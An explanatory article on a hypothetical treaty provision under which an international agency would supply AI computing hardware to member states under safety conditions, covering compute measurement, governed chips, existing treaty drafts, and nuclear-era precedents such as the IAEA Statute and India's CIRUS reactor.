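# An international agency that supplies safety-oriented AI hardware to its member states

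## What the provision would do

A supply clause is a treaty provision that would allow or require an international agency to provide AI computing equipment to its member states, on condition that they build and use AI under agreed safety rules. No such agency exists, and no treaty in force contains such a clause. The idea is part of a wider debate about whether countries can limit dangerous AI development without shutting most of the world out of the technology. Equipment is one thing an agency could offer states in return for what they give up by accepting limits.

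A hypothetical country of twenty million people has no advanced chips. Its universities want to test how foreign AI models behave in the national language, and later to train a modest model of their own. The government asks the agency for a cluster of about a thousand chips wired together to work as one machine. Agency staff ask what the machine is for, who will run it and whether the building can supply enough electricity, which would be a little over a megawatt. The government signs an agreement not to pass the chips on, to keep training jobs below an agreed size, to log the large ones, and to let inspectors in. The supplier state, meaning the country whose companies or laws control the chips, grants an export licence. When the chips arrive, agency staff record the serial numbers.

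Eight months after a delivery, two inspectors visit. They count the chips, compare the logs with the electricity bills and talk to the operators. Suppose sixty chips are missing, or a log shows a three-week job that nobody declared. The agency can complain, stop further deliveries or ask for the equipment back, but the equipment is already in a locked building on the territory of the recipient state, the member that received it. The declarations, counts and visits are the agreement's safeguards. Diversion is the use or transfer of the equipment for a purpose the agreement forbids.

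The universities' wish is realistic. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News Service report carried by allAfrica, describes a UN-backed scientific panel's brief on the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages. Current models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

Such an agency would supply AI hardware to member states and inspect it, two jobs that scholars usually treat separately. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 proposals for new bodies into seven models. Supplying the hardware falls under "distribution of benefits or access", and inspecting it under "enforcement of standards or restrictions". The review raises the possibility of a hybrid with a dual mandate, like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Doing both jobs would give the agency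 some leverage, since it could withhold the next delivery, but it would also give staff a reason to overlook a breach by a state whose project they had approved.

### Compute and how to count it

Compute is computing power for training or running AI systems. It is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, and the easiest of them for a treaty to regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Large AI projects need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them. Computing power is easy to measure. A handful of firms dominate several steps of chip production. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, so an agency cannot take back a model it has supplied, but it could in principle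 reclaim chips.

An AI chip is a processor specialised for AI calculations. The common kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed for drawing images, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers first use these chips to train a model, which learns from a large body of data as the chips repeatedly adjust its internal numbers. Training takes more computing power than any other part of development. People then use the chips to run the model, often in many copies at once, to answer questions, write code or do other work.

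The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each a single addition or multiplication. The size of a cluster is measured by how many operations it can perform per second. A convenient unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU that performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. A thousand of them perform about 10^18 operations a second. Thirty days is 2.6 million seconds, so the invented country's cluster could perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP a month. Real training jobs fall well short of this maximum because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40% of the maximum, the cluster would perform about 10^24 FLOP a month, roughly three times the compute used to train GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and far less than the leading companies use today.

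A limit on chips is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on training. The cluster can reach 10^25 FLOP with no added chips if it runs the same job for ten months, so an inspector has to know how long the chips worked together as well as how many there are. A limit on training also doesn't restrict running models. The recipient could download a capable model that someone else trained and published, and run many copies of it without approaching the agreed training limit. The unit itself omits a chip's memory and the speed of the links between chips, which both affect what a cluster can do.

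### Three meanings of "safety-oriented"

People could mean three quite different things by safety-oriented equipment, and drafters who left the phrase undefined would leave the agency to guess.

On the plainest reading, "safety-oriented AI hardware" means ordinary AI chips supplied for a good purpose, such as safety research, testing or a project that the agency has approved. The thousand processors in the invented case are of this kind. Nothing in the hardware limits it to safe uses. The same processor can run language tests one day and train a hacking tool the next, so safety depends on the recipient's promise and the inspectors' ability to check it. Keeping the cluster small is only a partial safeguard because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, some narrow models with dangerous capabilities need little compute. A state that already owns some chips can also run the approved project on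 the agency's machine and move its own chips to work it would rather not declare. Counting the supplied chips would not reveal this, because they would all still be in place.

Other designers would make the hardware safer by using governed chips, which have built-in functions that report or limit their location or use. Sastry and colleagues explore several such mechanisms, including physical limits on linking chips together, remote enforcement through the hardware, and a requirement that several parties consent before a risky training run can go ahead. The coauthors differ a good deal over which of these, if any, would be desirable. Governed chips shift much of the worry from the recipient to whoever controls the chips. If the recipient's engineers can defeat the limit, the agency has unknowingly supplied ordinary chips. If they can't, a foreign official may be able to switch off a machine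 on which a hospital depends. allAfrica reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants her government to be able to cut off access to a foreign laboratory's models in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". A recipient of governed chips would likewise have every reason to ask who can switch them off.

The last meaning covers equipment for verification or security, which does little or no AI work itself: tamper-evident seals, cameras, devices that record the traffic between chips, and computers that check attestations. An attestation is a cryptographically signed report from a chip about its identity, software or activity. Such equipment is of little use for training a frontier model, so diversion is a smaller worry than what the equipment records. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of strategic and commercial information, and threats to personal privacy, among the risks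 of governing compute. Monitoring equipment from an agency whose members include rival states carries both risks. It can also give false assurance if the host learns to feed it data that hides violations. Security equipment can protect a model that breaks the rules as well as one that follows them.

One delivery could combine all of these. An agency might send ordinary chips along with seals and cameras, or governed chips whose attestations go to its headquarters. The recipient's objections and the inspectors' work would depend on the combination.

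### Supply, permission, subsidy and remote access

A state can also get compute without an agency delivering hardware. The least generous arrangement is to let the state buy chips. Existing treaty drafts let members buy or keep chips under monitoring, which is very valuable, but only to a state with money and a willing seller. Such permission would not have helped the invented country if no company had wanted its order, or if the supplier state had refused the licence.

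A subsidy solves only the problem of cost. Governments already subsidise compute domestically, and Sastry and colleagues mention programmes for users outside the big technology companies. A recipient in another country would still need a seller and a licence. It would also normally own the chips it bought, so the agency would have a weaker claim to take them back than if it had lent them.

With remote access, the chips stay in somebody else's data centre and the user sends work to them over a network. This is by far the easiest arrangement to police, because the operator knows how many hours each customer has used and can end the service in minutes, and the user has no chips to resell. It would probably be enough for testing models in a national language. The drawback is that the user depends on the operator, who may be able to see the data, raise the price or close the account, and the host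 country's law governs all of it. A government that wants to process its citizens' health records on its own soil will want physical hardware instead.

Giving, lending or leasing hardware to member states makes the agency responsible for much more than providing remote access does. The agency has to obtain the chips, decide who owns them, arrange repairs and answer for where they go. Supplying hardware is justified only if it offers member states something that remote access cannot.

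### Who has the compute now

The need arises because AI compute is concentrated in a few countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research group that tracks AI hardware, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. Even China is far behind the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

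Those shares date from October 2026 and come from customs records, which miss smuggled chips, and estimates of domestic production. An older count used known GPU clusters. In May 2025, Epoch AI found about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset covered only 10–20% of world performance that March, but considers the overall distribution broadly representative. The two methods are very different, so their agreement on the American share is some reason to believe it, but the Chinese figure is less certain.

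Germany, Japan and France used to lead in high-performance computing but had only marginal shares in the 2025 count. Rich countries can therefore lack AI compute too, and some would apply to an agency that supplied every state short of chips.

Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data do not cover every owner. A country can therefore host a large data centre and have very little say over what runs there. An agency would also have to bid against these five companies for hardware.

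World AI computing capacity is growing fast enough to matter for the design of a supply clause. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and finds that it has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. The invented country's thousand chips would be about one part in 17,000 of that total. If growth continued at that rate, the cluster's share would fall to less than a third of its starting level after a year without additions. A state that joined for the compute would therefore soon ask for more.

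### The political position in December 2026

On 23 November 2026, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he set a one-year deadline. According to the UN's own report, in allAfrica, he asked states to "begin discussions", a more modest request. He leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

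The framework reportedly includes shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support to help every country put these into practice. None of the reported contents concern chips. The support for countries might one day include equipment, as might the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building that Guterres has also proposed, but the reports mention no such plan. He called for common methods to evaluate and verify risks when he spoke to the Security Council the next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Verification might eventually need its own hardware, though Xinhua's account doesn't mention any.

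Xinhua reports that other participants at Bridgetown proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies work together to give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs. Of the proposals under discussion at the end of 2026, this was the closest to a supply clause, but it still fell short of one. The report describes no agency to run the pools and no safety conditions on their use, and most users would get remote access to a machine in a neighbouring country rather than hardware of their own.

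The other text is the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a declaration promoted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Governments and companies began signing it on 9 November, and counts of the signers vary because it stayed open to new endorsements. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states and nine companies. By the Bridgetown summit, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Neither published list includes the United States or China, where more than four-fifths of the compute is located.

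The declaration's signers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, accountability for the companies that develop them, and shared warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to have ways to shut down their models. The declaration sets no common limit on risk, capability or training size, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. It doesn't mention chips, compute or access to hardware, although it opens with the hope of AI that is "widely available to all". The Dutch copy and the French presidency's copy, in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the matters on which the signers want immediate results, but the Canadian copy omits the word.

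In a video message to Bridgetown, Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles to get access to markets, allAfrica reports. A supply clause would apply the same principle to states, which would have to meet a condition to receive chips.

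## What treaty drafts and proposals say about supplying hardware

Researchers and campaigners have written far more detailed texts than the ones governments discussed in 2026, and several deal directly with chips. Most go no further than permission to buy or keep monitored chips. A few list computing infrastructure among the benefits that members might share. None makes the agency a general supplier of hardware, and no draft from 2026 or earlier appears to contain an explicit supply clause.

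### The MIRI drafts

The most detailed rules on chips come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that building superintelligence with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. MIRI has written two versions of a treaty that would stop work towards it, possibly for decades. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (September 2025), is on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), reworks the first as an agreement that the United States and China would lead. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) condenses the second version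 article by article.

Both versions set the same limits on training. A run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state must report the run beforehand, hand over the code and let the agency monitor the work. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal. Post-training (further training of an existing model) has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low enough that no member could train another model like DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model from January 2025, whose training Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Members could still run DeepSeek-R1, because the limits apply only to training.

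Any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents would have to go into a declared facility where the agency can monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Smaller sets may stay where they are as long as nobody links them together. At 40% of their maximum speed, sixteen H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, six months to reach 10^23 and five years to reach 10^24. The exemption therefore barely weakens the ban on large training runs, but a patient user could use uninspected chips to break the post-training limit.

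This regime would be strict for the invented country with its thousand chips. Its cluster is more than sixty times the exempt size. Training on it would reach the reporting threshold in seven hours, the post-training limit in three days and the level at which training is banned outright in a month. The post-training limit would apply if the universities wanted to teach an existing model the national language, because the September draft treats any further training of a model older than the treaty as post-training. The draft also presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, so the government could face that accusation even if it was only training a translation model. The agency's council could make exceptions by a two-thirds vote for activities such as medical technology and safety evaluations.

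In return, the state would mainly get permission to trade AI chips with other members. Under the September draft, a sale or transfer of AI chips between members has a presumption of approval, meaning the agency allows it unless it has a reason to refuse. Sales to non-members have a presumption of denial. The agency must get at least 14 days' notice of a transfer and the chance to watch it. The presumption of approval binds only the agency, so sellers and supplier states can still refuse.

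The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter. The agency would approve their sale to a member only after assessing whether that state might divert them or leave the treaty. According to the notes to this article on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, this is because a country could join, build up an industry and then withdraw, and a chip factory can keep producing for much longer than the few years that chips usually last. By the same reasoning, an agency would do better to supply chips than the means of making them, because recipients would then continue to depend on new deliveries.

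The notes also list the ability to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join. Protective actions under the draft can include sabotage, seizure and military attack, so joining partly protects a state from the other members. A state that only wants remote access would gain little by joining, because non-members could still rent time on monitored chips in member states, though MIRI leaves open a ban on this.

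One passage in the September draft comes close to providing for hardware supply. Members pay compulsory contributions to the agency's regular budget, and can add voluntary ones for safety research and for capacity-building in member states, including "test bed development" and beneficial uses of safe AI. A test bed might well need chips, but the draft doesn't mention buying any, and the agency couldn't guarantee support to any particular state because the funding is voluntary.

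The November version gives the two leading AI powers much more control over access than the earlier draft, which has a council of five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. In the November version, as MIRI describes it, the council at first consists of the United States and China and decides unanimously. Either could veto decisions of the technical body, which would have to approve every sale of advanced chips or chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues suggest that "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" could encourage other states to join. They don't specify in that phrase who would provide the infrastructure, and "access" could equally mean time on a remote machine or chips in the recipient's own building.

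MIRI's drafts are much more specific about taking hardware away than about supplying it. In both versions, the council can require a state to give up AI hardware after a breach. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, and under the September draft it must use that time to move its clusters into custody the agency approves or make them permanently inoperable. This applies even to chips the state bought itself, and the withdrawal article provides no compensation.

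### Promises to share benefits

Other drafts offer benefits only in general terms. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulation above 10^21. Article VII is a single sentence committing the parties to collaborate in good faith on measures to spread the benefits of safe AI around the world. It doesn't specify any hardware, supplier or recipient, so a government could refuse to supply any chips and still claim to be collaborating in good faith. The parties promise only to negotiate about creating an agency, whose listed tasks are verification, research and adjusting the thresholds.

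Miotti drew on a blueprint by Tolga Bilge, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (2023). Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) write in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that the treaty would create an international commission and a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would develop the models above 10^23 FLOP. Their account doesn't mention chips for member states. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* also calls for a shared laboratory, and for access to the APIs of safe models. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on somebody else's computers, so members could use the models without receiving any hardware.

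Scholefield and colleagues, who reviewed proposals from 2023 onwards, consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives for joining a treaty. Yet the provisions they recommend for their own treaty include neither. They list a compute threshold, audits, reporting by cloud companies and oversight of the chip supply chain. Under these provisions, a state without chips would take on duties but receive no equipment.

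### Chips as a reward for compliance

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives access to chips a much larger part. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and monitor companies and data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Compliant states could buy them. Belfield expects this to work because chips become outdated quickly. A state that lost access would soon fall behind, and it could regain access by complying again.

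Only a few states would have to agree, since the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and everyone else would depend on them. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is the more likely outcome, and concedes that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent the limits.

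The agreement only permits purchases, but Belfield's agency would also have a duty to promote access to AI, which could include "capacity-building on skills and compute infrastructure". No other proposal here comes as close to giving the agency a mandate to supply hardware, though the phrase could mean anything from training technicians to building a data centre. Belfield also reports that a French national commission recommended a "1% AI" mechanism to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries and, separately, a world AI organisation to set binding standards.

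Robert Trager and others proposed in 2023 that an International AI Organisation should certify whole countries. According to Scholefield and colleagues, a country would have to meet international standards and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries in return for market access. Belfield's agency would instead monitor individual firms and facilities, though Belfield regards the two approaches as points on a spectrum. The difference matters for supplied hardware because a country with excellent laws can still lose sixty chips from one building.

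*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a firmer duty to provide something. The United States and its democratic allies would lead a group whose members regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and keep chips and cloud computing from outsiders who might undercut them. The states that gain most from AI would have to contribute to the sharing. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, dedicated inference capacity, domestic capacity-building and cash. Dedicated inference capacity is computing power that a provider reserves for running trained models, and it can stay in the provider's data centre. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might break the agreement and keep the compute.

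*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes an explicit subsidy for hardware. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants pilot programmes to help pay for governed chips in public services such as health systems, farm advice and education, with money from development banks, agreements between governments or special funds. Regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union would check the attestations, so that the task didn't fall to rich countries alone. The initial rules would require a signed record of large training runs, limit the most capable models to approved machines and make the hardware check in at intervals. Hardware that missed a check-in would lose some capability but keep working.

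This plan separates funding from inspection, so inspectors avoid the conflict of interest they would face in an agency that did both. But nobody is obliged to fund the pilots. Gomes also does not specify how many chips a country would get, who would own them, or whether anyone could take them back.

| Proposal | What a member state would get | Who would provide it | Main condition | After breach or exit |
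|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, September 2025 (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | Presumed approval to buy chips; possible help with capacity-building | Sellers; voluntary donors | Training limits and monitored clusters | State may have to give up hardware after a breach, and must remove or disable clusters on leaving |
| MIRI, November 2025 (Scher and colleagues) | Purchases with approval; possible access to AI infrastructure | Sellers; provider of infrastructure unspecified | The same training limits, with US and Chinese control | State may have to give up hardware after a breach, and must cooperate for a year before leaving |
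| Miotti | Unspecified benefits of safe AI | Unspecified | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Six months' notice to leave; no rule on returning hardware |
| Belfield | Right to import advanced chips; possible help with infrastructure | Sellers; the agency for infrastructure | Agency finds the state compliant | No more imports until it complies |
| Trager and others (as in Scholefield and colleagues) | Trade with certified states | Certified states | International standards and trade limits | Certified states restrict trade in AI products |
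| O'Keefe | Model access, inference capacity, capacity-building or cash | States that gain most from AI | Domestic safety rules and export limits | Expulsion and loss of advanced hardware and software |
| Gomes | Subsidised governed chips for public services | Development banks, governments or special funds | Attestation and regular check-ins | Suspended certificate, then possible export controls |

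### What a supply clause must settle

The annotations to the September draft note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection arrangements to agreements between each country and the IAEA. A supply clause could likewise leave quantities and dates to an agreement with each recipient, but the drafters would still have to settle seven matters in either the treaty or that agreement.

1. Equipment. MIRI defines "AI chips" separately from "AI hardware", which also covers networking equipment, power supplies and cooling. A promise of chips alone would leave the invented country with a thousand processors and no way to connect them. The clause also has to cover repairs and replacements, or the machine will be obsolete within a few years.

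2. Eligibility. Somebody has to decide which states qualify, and whether a qualifying state has a right to equipment or only a right to apply. Under Belfield's scheme, the agency's finding of compliance is enough to permit a purchase. In MIRI's later version, either the United States or China could block one.

3. Title, or legal ownership. The agency can keep title and lend the equipment, or pass title to the recipient. A loan makes recovery simpler in law. It also leaves the agency with the loss if a building burns down, unless the agreement makes the recipient pay.

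4. Permitted use. Training limits don't cover running models, so the clause needs a list of approved projects or forbidden uses. It also has to provide for changes of plan. The universities in the invented case want to begin with tests and train a model later, and someone would have to approve the change.

5. Inspection. Under the September draft, states update a register of their clusters every 90 days and accept continuous verification on site. They must also open a suspected site within 24 hours of a challenge inspection, up to 20 times a year. A supply clause could borrow these terms, but it would have to settle whether inspectors may also look at chips that the agency didn't supply.

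6. Onward transfer. A state can pass on computing power without moving a chip, by renting time to a customer abroad. MIRI's 14-day notice applies only to transfers of the chips themselves, so a supply clause needs its own rule on remote customers. Scrap needs one too. MIRI treats a broken chip as a working one until the agency certifies its destruction, which makes it harder to write off good chips and sell them.

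7. Return on breach or withdrawal. The clause needs a deadline, a destination, someone to pay for the shipping and a penalty for refusal. Twelve months may suit a state that has to dismantle a whole industry, but it is a long time to wait for a thousand borrowed chips after a serious breach. Even a prompt return would leave the recipient with copies of any models it had trained, so the clause has to deal with those as well.

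## What the nuclear and chemical agencies supplied, and what followed

The 1956 Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) allows the agency to provide nuclear material and equipment to member states, inspect how they use them and call for their return. The agency has rarely supplied anything large. Most states got their reactors and fuel directly from other states and companies, and India used what it received to make a nuclear explosive. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a narrower supply clause for protective goods such as gas masks.

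### Fuel that was supposed to be useless for bombs

The idea of supplying a safe version of a dangerous material dates from March 1946. A committee under Dean Acheson, later US secretary of state, and a group of consultants under David Lilienthal wrote the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They concluded that inspection could never give reasonable security if states ran their own plutonium plants and merely promised not to build bombs. They therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and that states be allowed to run less dangerous reactors under licence.

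The authority would lease denatured uranium or plutonium to these licensed reactors. Denaturing means mixing the explosive form of an element with another form, or isotope, of the same element, so that the mixture works as reactor fuel but not in a bomb. The two isotopes react alike, so a recipient can't separate them by ordinary chemistry. Because the authority would still own the fuel, it would have grounds to visit the reactors, and it would send researchers who also worked as inspectors. The consultants estimated that a state seizing the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

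Time magazine called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the plan, and some readers took it for a complete solution. Twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Hans Bethe, corrected them in a statement that the State Department released on 9 April 1946. They wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. A state would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only months if it already had the plants. With some materials, denaturing would merely make the bomb much weaker.

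The Soviet Union rejected the American plan based on the report, but the belief in denatured plutonium survived. Jones (2018), in *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, traces the belief to a wartime setback. Reactors inevitably produce some plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and make the explosion much weaker. This forced the Los Alamos laboratory to abandon its first plutonium bomb design in 1944. The laboratory soon had a different design that worked, but people kept hoping that enough plutonium-240 would spoil any bomb.

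Los Alamos apparently studied the question in the 1950s and 1960s, and the United States carried out a relevant nuclear test in 1962. The results were secret, so in 1970 J. Carson Mark, who directed the laboratory's theoretical division, could only hint at them by warning that the old notions about denaturing were "dangerously exaggerated". In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. It defended the deal by claiming that weapons plutonium could contain no more than 2% plutonium-240, though American weapons plutonium had contained more than that since 1949. In 1976 Jones and others found declassified memos from 1945 showing that the Nagasaki bomb would have yielded about a kiloton even if the reaction had started at the worst moment.

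Jones wants to ban plutonium fuel in states without nuclear weapons, so he has a stake in the argument. But the US government, which made the bombs, agrees with him on the main point. The Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) describes virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes as usable in a weapon, though some are less convenient.

Denaturing works much better for uranium than for plutonium. Low-enriched uranium, in which less than 20% is the explosive isotope, is useless for a bomb until somebody enriches it further, and most power reactors run on it. This safeguard works only as long as the recipient has no enrichment plant. Anyone who supplies governed chips will have to ask whether the built-in limit works and what a recipient would need to remove it. Secrecy made the first question harder to answer for plutonium, because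 the people who knew how weak the limit was could not publish the evidence.

### Atoms for Peace and the Statute

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the UN in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Under his plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would give part of their nuclear material to the agency, which would distribute it for peaceful work, especially generating electricity in countries short of power. Fischer explains in *Looking back* (1987) that the main purpose was disarmament, because the donations would shrink both stockpiles until neither side could launch a knock-out blow. The peace researcher Sophia Hatz and a coauthor describe the plan as also offering a bargain to other states, which would accept limits and oversight in return for access to the technology.

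The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that this would spread weapons-grade material around the world. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, doubted him until an aide explained that Molotov was better informed than he was. When the Soviets later asked how the Americans meant to stop the spread, the Americans could answer only that "ways could be found". Fischer, who worked at the agency for more than two decades, tells the story in his history of it (1997).

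Three years later the governments had a detailed text, the IAEA Statute. Under Article IX, members tell the agency how much material they are ready to provide, and can store it themselves until it is needed. The agency can then require a donor to deliver some of it to another member "without delay". A donor cannot reserve its contribution for a favoured project, and can change the amount only with the approval of the agency's Board of Governors. In *New Framework for the Utilization of Nuclear Energy in the 21st Century*, written when he was the agency's legal adviser, Rautenbach concludes that a supplier could not easily back out just because it disliked a recipient. He also notes that the supplier's own licensing and consent laws still have to be considered, so an export control could hold up a delivery that the Board had approved.

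Equipment gets much less attention. Article X, a single sentence, allows members to offer services, equipment and facilities to the agency. It doesn't cover spare parts, upgrades or what happens when the equipment becomes obsolete, all of which would matter more for a computing cluster than for uranium.

Under Article XI, a government seeking help applies with an explanation of its project, and the agency may send experts to look at the site. The Board considers, among other things, whether the project is technically sound, whether the state has the money and staff to run it, whether the state could get the goods elsewhere, and the special needs of poorer regions. The agency can supply the goods itself or arrange for a member to do so. The recipient signs an agreement covering charges, inventions and disputes, in which it also promises not to further "any military purpose" and accepts safeguards.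 The invented country could apply for its thousand chips under a similar procedure. Most Board decisions need only a simple majority, so neither superpower has the veto that MIRI's later draft would give the United States and China.

Under Article XII, inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for the material and check that the state is keeping its promise. They can also question anyone whose job involves the supplied items. The agency examines the design of a plant beforehand, partly to make sure inspectors will be able to do their work. If inspectors find a breach, the Board tells the state to correct it and informs all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state still doesn't comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off help and call for the return of what the state received. Leaving the agency does not cancel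 a state's obligations under a project agreement.

The IAEA has no means of taking back the goods it supplies. Wasil (2024) stresses in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that it depends on the Security Council and individual states for enforcement. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the same weakness. It suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021 after finding a violation, but Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. A state with a powerful ally could likewise keep chips lent to it by an AI hardware agency.

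### Why states traded directly

In 1957 the Soviet Union offered the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) 50 kilograms of uranium-235, the explosive isotope, Britain offered 20, and the United States offered 5,070. *The Broker Function of the IAEA*, an article in the agency's bulletin from about 1973, counted roughly 160 transfers in the previous six years, of a few milligrams to several kilograms each. The agency had never physically received any material and kept no stock, and most of what the three governments had offered was still unused at the end of the 1960s.

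The agency had begun work just as its expected customers disappeared. By 1957 there was a glut of nuclear material, which Eisenhower had assumed would be scarce, and competitive nuclear power was further off than he had imagined. Another early IAEA article reported that world reserves of uranium and thorium were also larger than people had believed. An AI agency would probably find much more demand for its help, but suppliers would have less hardware to spare.

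Politics also favoured direct trade. According to Fischer's history, many members of the US Congress wanted to choose the recipients themselves, apply American safeguards and keep nuclear material away from the Soviet Union and its allies. The United States had cooperation agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959, and the Soviet Union had them with 26 by 1968. Both used reactors to win goodwill, and a donor earns less of it by giving through an international agency. The Soviet Union required no inspections, but it made recipients promise to return the used fuel.

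Buying through the agency usually just added paperwork. The agency normally passed on the supplier's price and conditions, and a transfer needed both a supply agreement and a project agreement. Mexico and Yugoslavia did buy power reactors through it, because their governments wanted some political distance from the real supplier. The equipment still went straight from the manufacturer to the buyer, and Fischer calls the agency's part "purely pro forma". A broker for AI chips would have to offer something a seller can't, such as a lower price, a loan or a licence that the buyer could not otherwise get.

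The smaller projects were closer to what a poor state might want from an AI agency. The United States gave $50,000 worth of nuclear material a year from 1960, mainly as fuel for research reactors, and West Germany donated training reactors to Argentina and Mexico. China supplied Nigeria with a miniature research reactor and enriched uranium under the two countries' *Project and Supply Agreement* with the IAEA. In 2018, after engineers converted the reactor to run on low-enriched fuel, its highly enriched fuel went back to China. This went smoothly because Nigeria agreed to the return and received a replacement.

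Most help eventually took the form of technical assistance (training, experts and specialised equipment), worth about $60 million a year by the mid-1990s. Officials soon decided that this assistance did not count as "Agency projects" under the Statute, so the Board didn't have to approve each case and the agency didn't have to apply safeguards. The exemption was sensible for a training course or a medical instrument, but an AI agency that copied it could end up sending out chips in many small batches, none large enough to trigger an inspection.

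### A Canadian reactor and India's 1974 test

CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada supplied to India, shows how little a supplier can do to enforce a vague promise. In April 1956, before the IAEA existed, Canada agreed to provide the reactor as aid under the Colombo Plan, a development programme for Asia. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), a summary of the agreement, India provided the site and local labour, while Canada paid the outside costs of design, manufacture and supervision, and trained the operators. The United States supplied the heavy water that the reactor needed to keep its chain reaction going. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes.

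An American official thought Canada's safeguards were so weak that they amounted to none, according to a memo published by the National Security Archive. India would run the reactor on a mixture of Canadian and other fuel, and nobody could tell which plutonium came from which. India could choose to offer Canada an equivalent amount of plutonium at the market price. Canada also had first refusal on any plutonium India didn't want to keep, but this didn't prevent India from keeping it all. An AI agency would face a similar problem if a recipient trained a forbidden model on borrowed chips connected to its own, because nobody could tell which chips had produced it.

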